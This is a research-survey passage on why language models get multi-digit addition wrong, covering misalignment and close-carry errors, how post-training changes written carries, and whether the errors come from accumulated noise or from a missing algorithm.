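Most of the errors Bie and colleagues found in decimal sums fall into two groups. In a misalignment error, at least the first six digits of the answer match the sum with one operand shifted by up to ten places. In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one, and the total of the column to its right, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. The model carried when the total was 9 or failed to carry when it was 10.

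Misalignment and close-carry errors together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude mostly made close-carry errors, while Gemini and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the operands. Large models thus have trouble with the same two parts of addition as small ones.

Binary may also be harder because it has more close carries, columns where the total just reaches the point of carrying or falls one short. When the digits are random, about 20% of decimal columns have a total of 9 or 10, while 75% of binary columns have a total of 1 or 2. A model that is equally error-prone in every such column would have almost four times as many chances to go wrong in a binary sum of the same length.

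Bie and colleagues propose that a model makes an error at each close carry independently with probability *p*, so it gets a sum with *n* close carries right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. They checked this on decimal sums with exactly 15 close carries. The position of the first error roughly matched the prediction, particularly for Gemma 3 27B. Independent errors can explain carry mistakes in decimal sums, but not the steep fall in the binary curves.

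Some errors fit neither group. In their conference slides, Raju and Netrapalli show a model that added 9627541239 and 2928938366 and answered 12556479065 instead of 12556479605. It had swapped the neighbouring digits 6 and 0.

### Carries in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can store each carry in the text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, published by Niall Dalton in November 2026, examines how this changes during post-training, the training after pretraining. Dalton used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with public versions from three successive stages. The first stage trains on example answers, the second on preferences between answers, and the third uses reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The test problems were decimal sums of two, four and six digits.

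Dalton gave each version the working that the others had written and asked for a final answer. All three versions were more accurate when given the final version's working, and they did about equally well when given the same working. The later training seems to have improved how the model writes its working more than how it uses it.

The model's internal representation of carries changed much less. Probes detected carries about equally well in the first and final versions, but Dalton could not reliably control the answer by altering that representation. In 64 pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column, copying internal vectors from one sum to the other never produced the expected answer. A method that learned which part of a vector to swap worked in 1.6% of cases for the first version and 12.5% for the final one. The model may spread the carry over many vectors, or these methods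 may have made changes in the wrong places.

Dalton also blocked the model's attention to parts of its working. Blocking the step that used a carry was no more disruptive than blocking a random step, probably because the step before it usually states the same carry, as in "write 2, carry 1". When Dalton blocked both steps, the final version changed the digit in that column more often than when Dalton blocked two random steps. This suggests that the model relies on the written carry, but the evidence is imperfect because blocking both steps also disrupted other digits.

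These experiments covered only answers the model finished. The final version often failed to stop on six-digit sums, so longer reasoning can cause a new kind of failure even when it helps with carries.

### Accumulated noise or a missing algorithm

A model may have learned a correct method but carry it out unreliably, or it may lack a method that works for long sums. Both explanations predict lower accuracy as sums get longer, but their other predictions differ.

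| Test | Accumulated noise | Missing algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| repeat the same sum many times | right on some attempts | wrong nearly every time |
| compare sums of the same length | errors on all kinds of sums | errors mainly on sums that need the missing step |
| describe a correct method in the prompt | little change, unless digits become easier to find | a large improvement |

Raju and Netrapalli favour noise as the explanation for errors on longer inputs. They put the whole algorithm for a dynamic programming task in the prompt, but accuracy still fell with length along the predicted curve. They also labelled each digit in a multiplication problem with a power of *x*, much as index hints label columns. Flash did better with these labels than Pro did without them.

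Their decimal addition results show that the method also matters. In one prompt, they told the models to list the digits, reverse the lists, pair up the digits and then handle the carries. On 20-digit sums, the fitted accuracy rose from 45% to 95% for R1 and from 50% to 79% for Flash. Pro's results had been erratic but now followed the curve. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that Pro had been using different methods at different lengths. Pairing the digits also makes them easier to find, so the improvement doesn't prove that the models lacked an algorithm.

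Repeated attempts at multiplication have revealed both kinds of failure. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the model R1-14B got 14% of six-digit products in base 7 right on the first attempt and solved 84% within 32 attempts. If every attempt at every problem had a 14% chance of success, it would have solved about 99%, so some problems were persistently harder for it. A smaller model, R1-1.5B, solved none of the seven-digit products in 32 attempts. Giving models repeated attempts at binary sums would help to distinguish noise from a missing algorithm.

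An experiment on small Qwen2.5 models shows that a pretrained network can implement a much better addition algorithm than the one it has learned. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote procedures for decimal addition directly into the models' weights. The agent could test its work only on practice problems of up to 12 digits, but all ten modified models correctly answered every test problem of up to 30 digits. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model became less accurate as the numbers grew, and so did a version fine-tuned on the same practice problems.

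According to the agent's reports, the new procedures can fail when a carry reaches a run of five to eight consecutive columns whose digits add up to 9. The binary equivalent, a run of columns whose digits add up to 1, is far more common, so a binary adder with the same limit would fail much more often on random sums.
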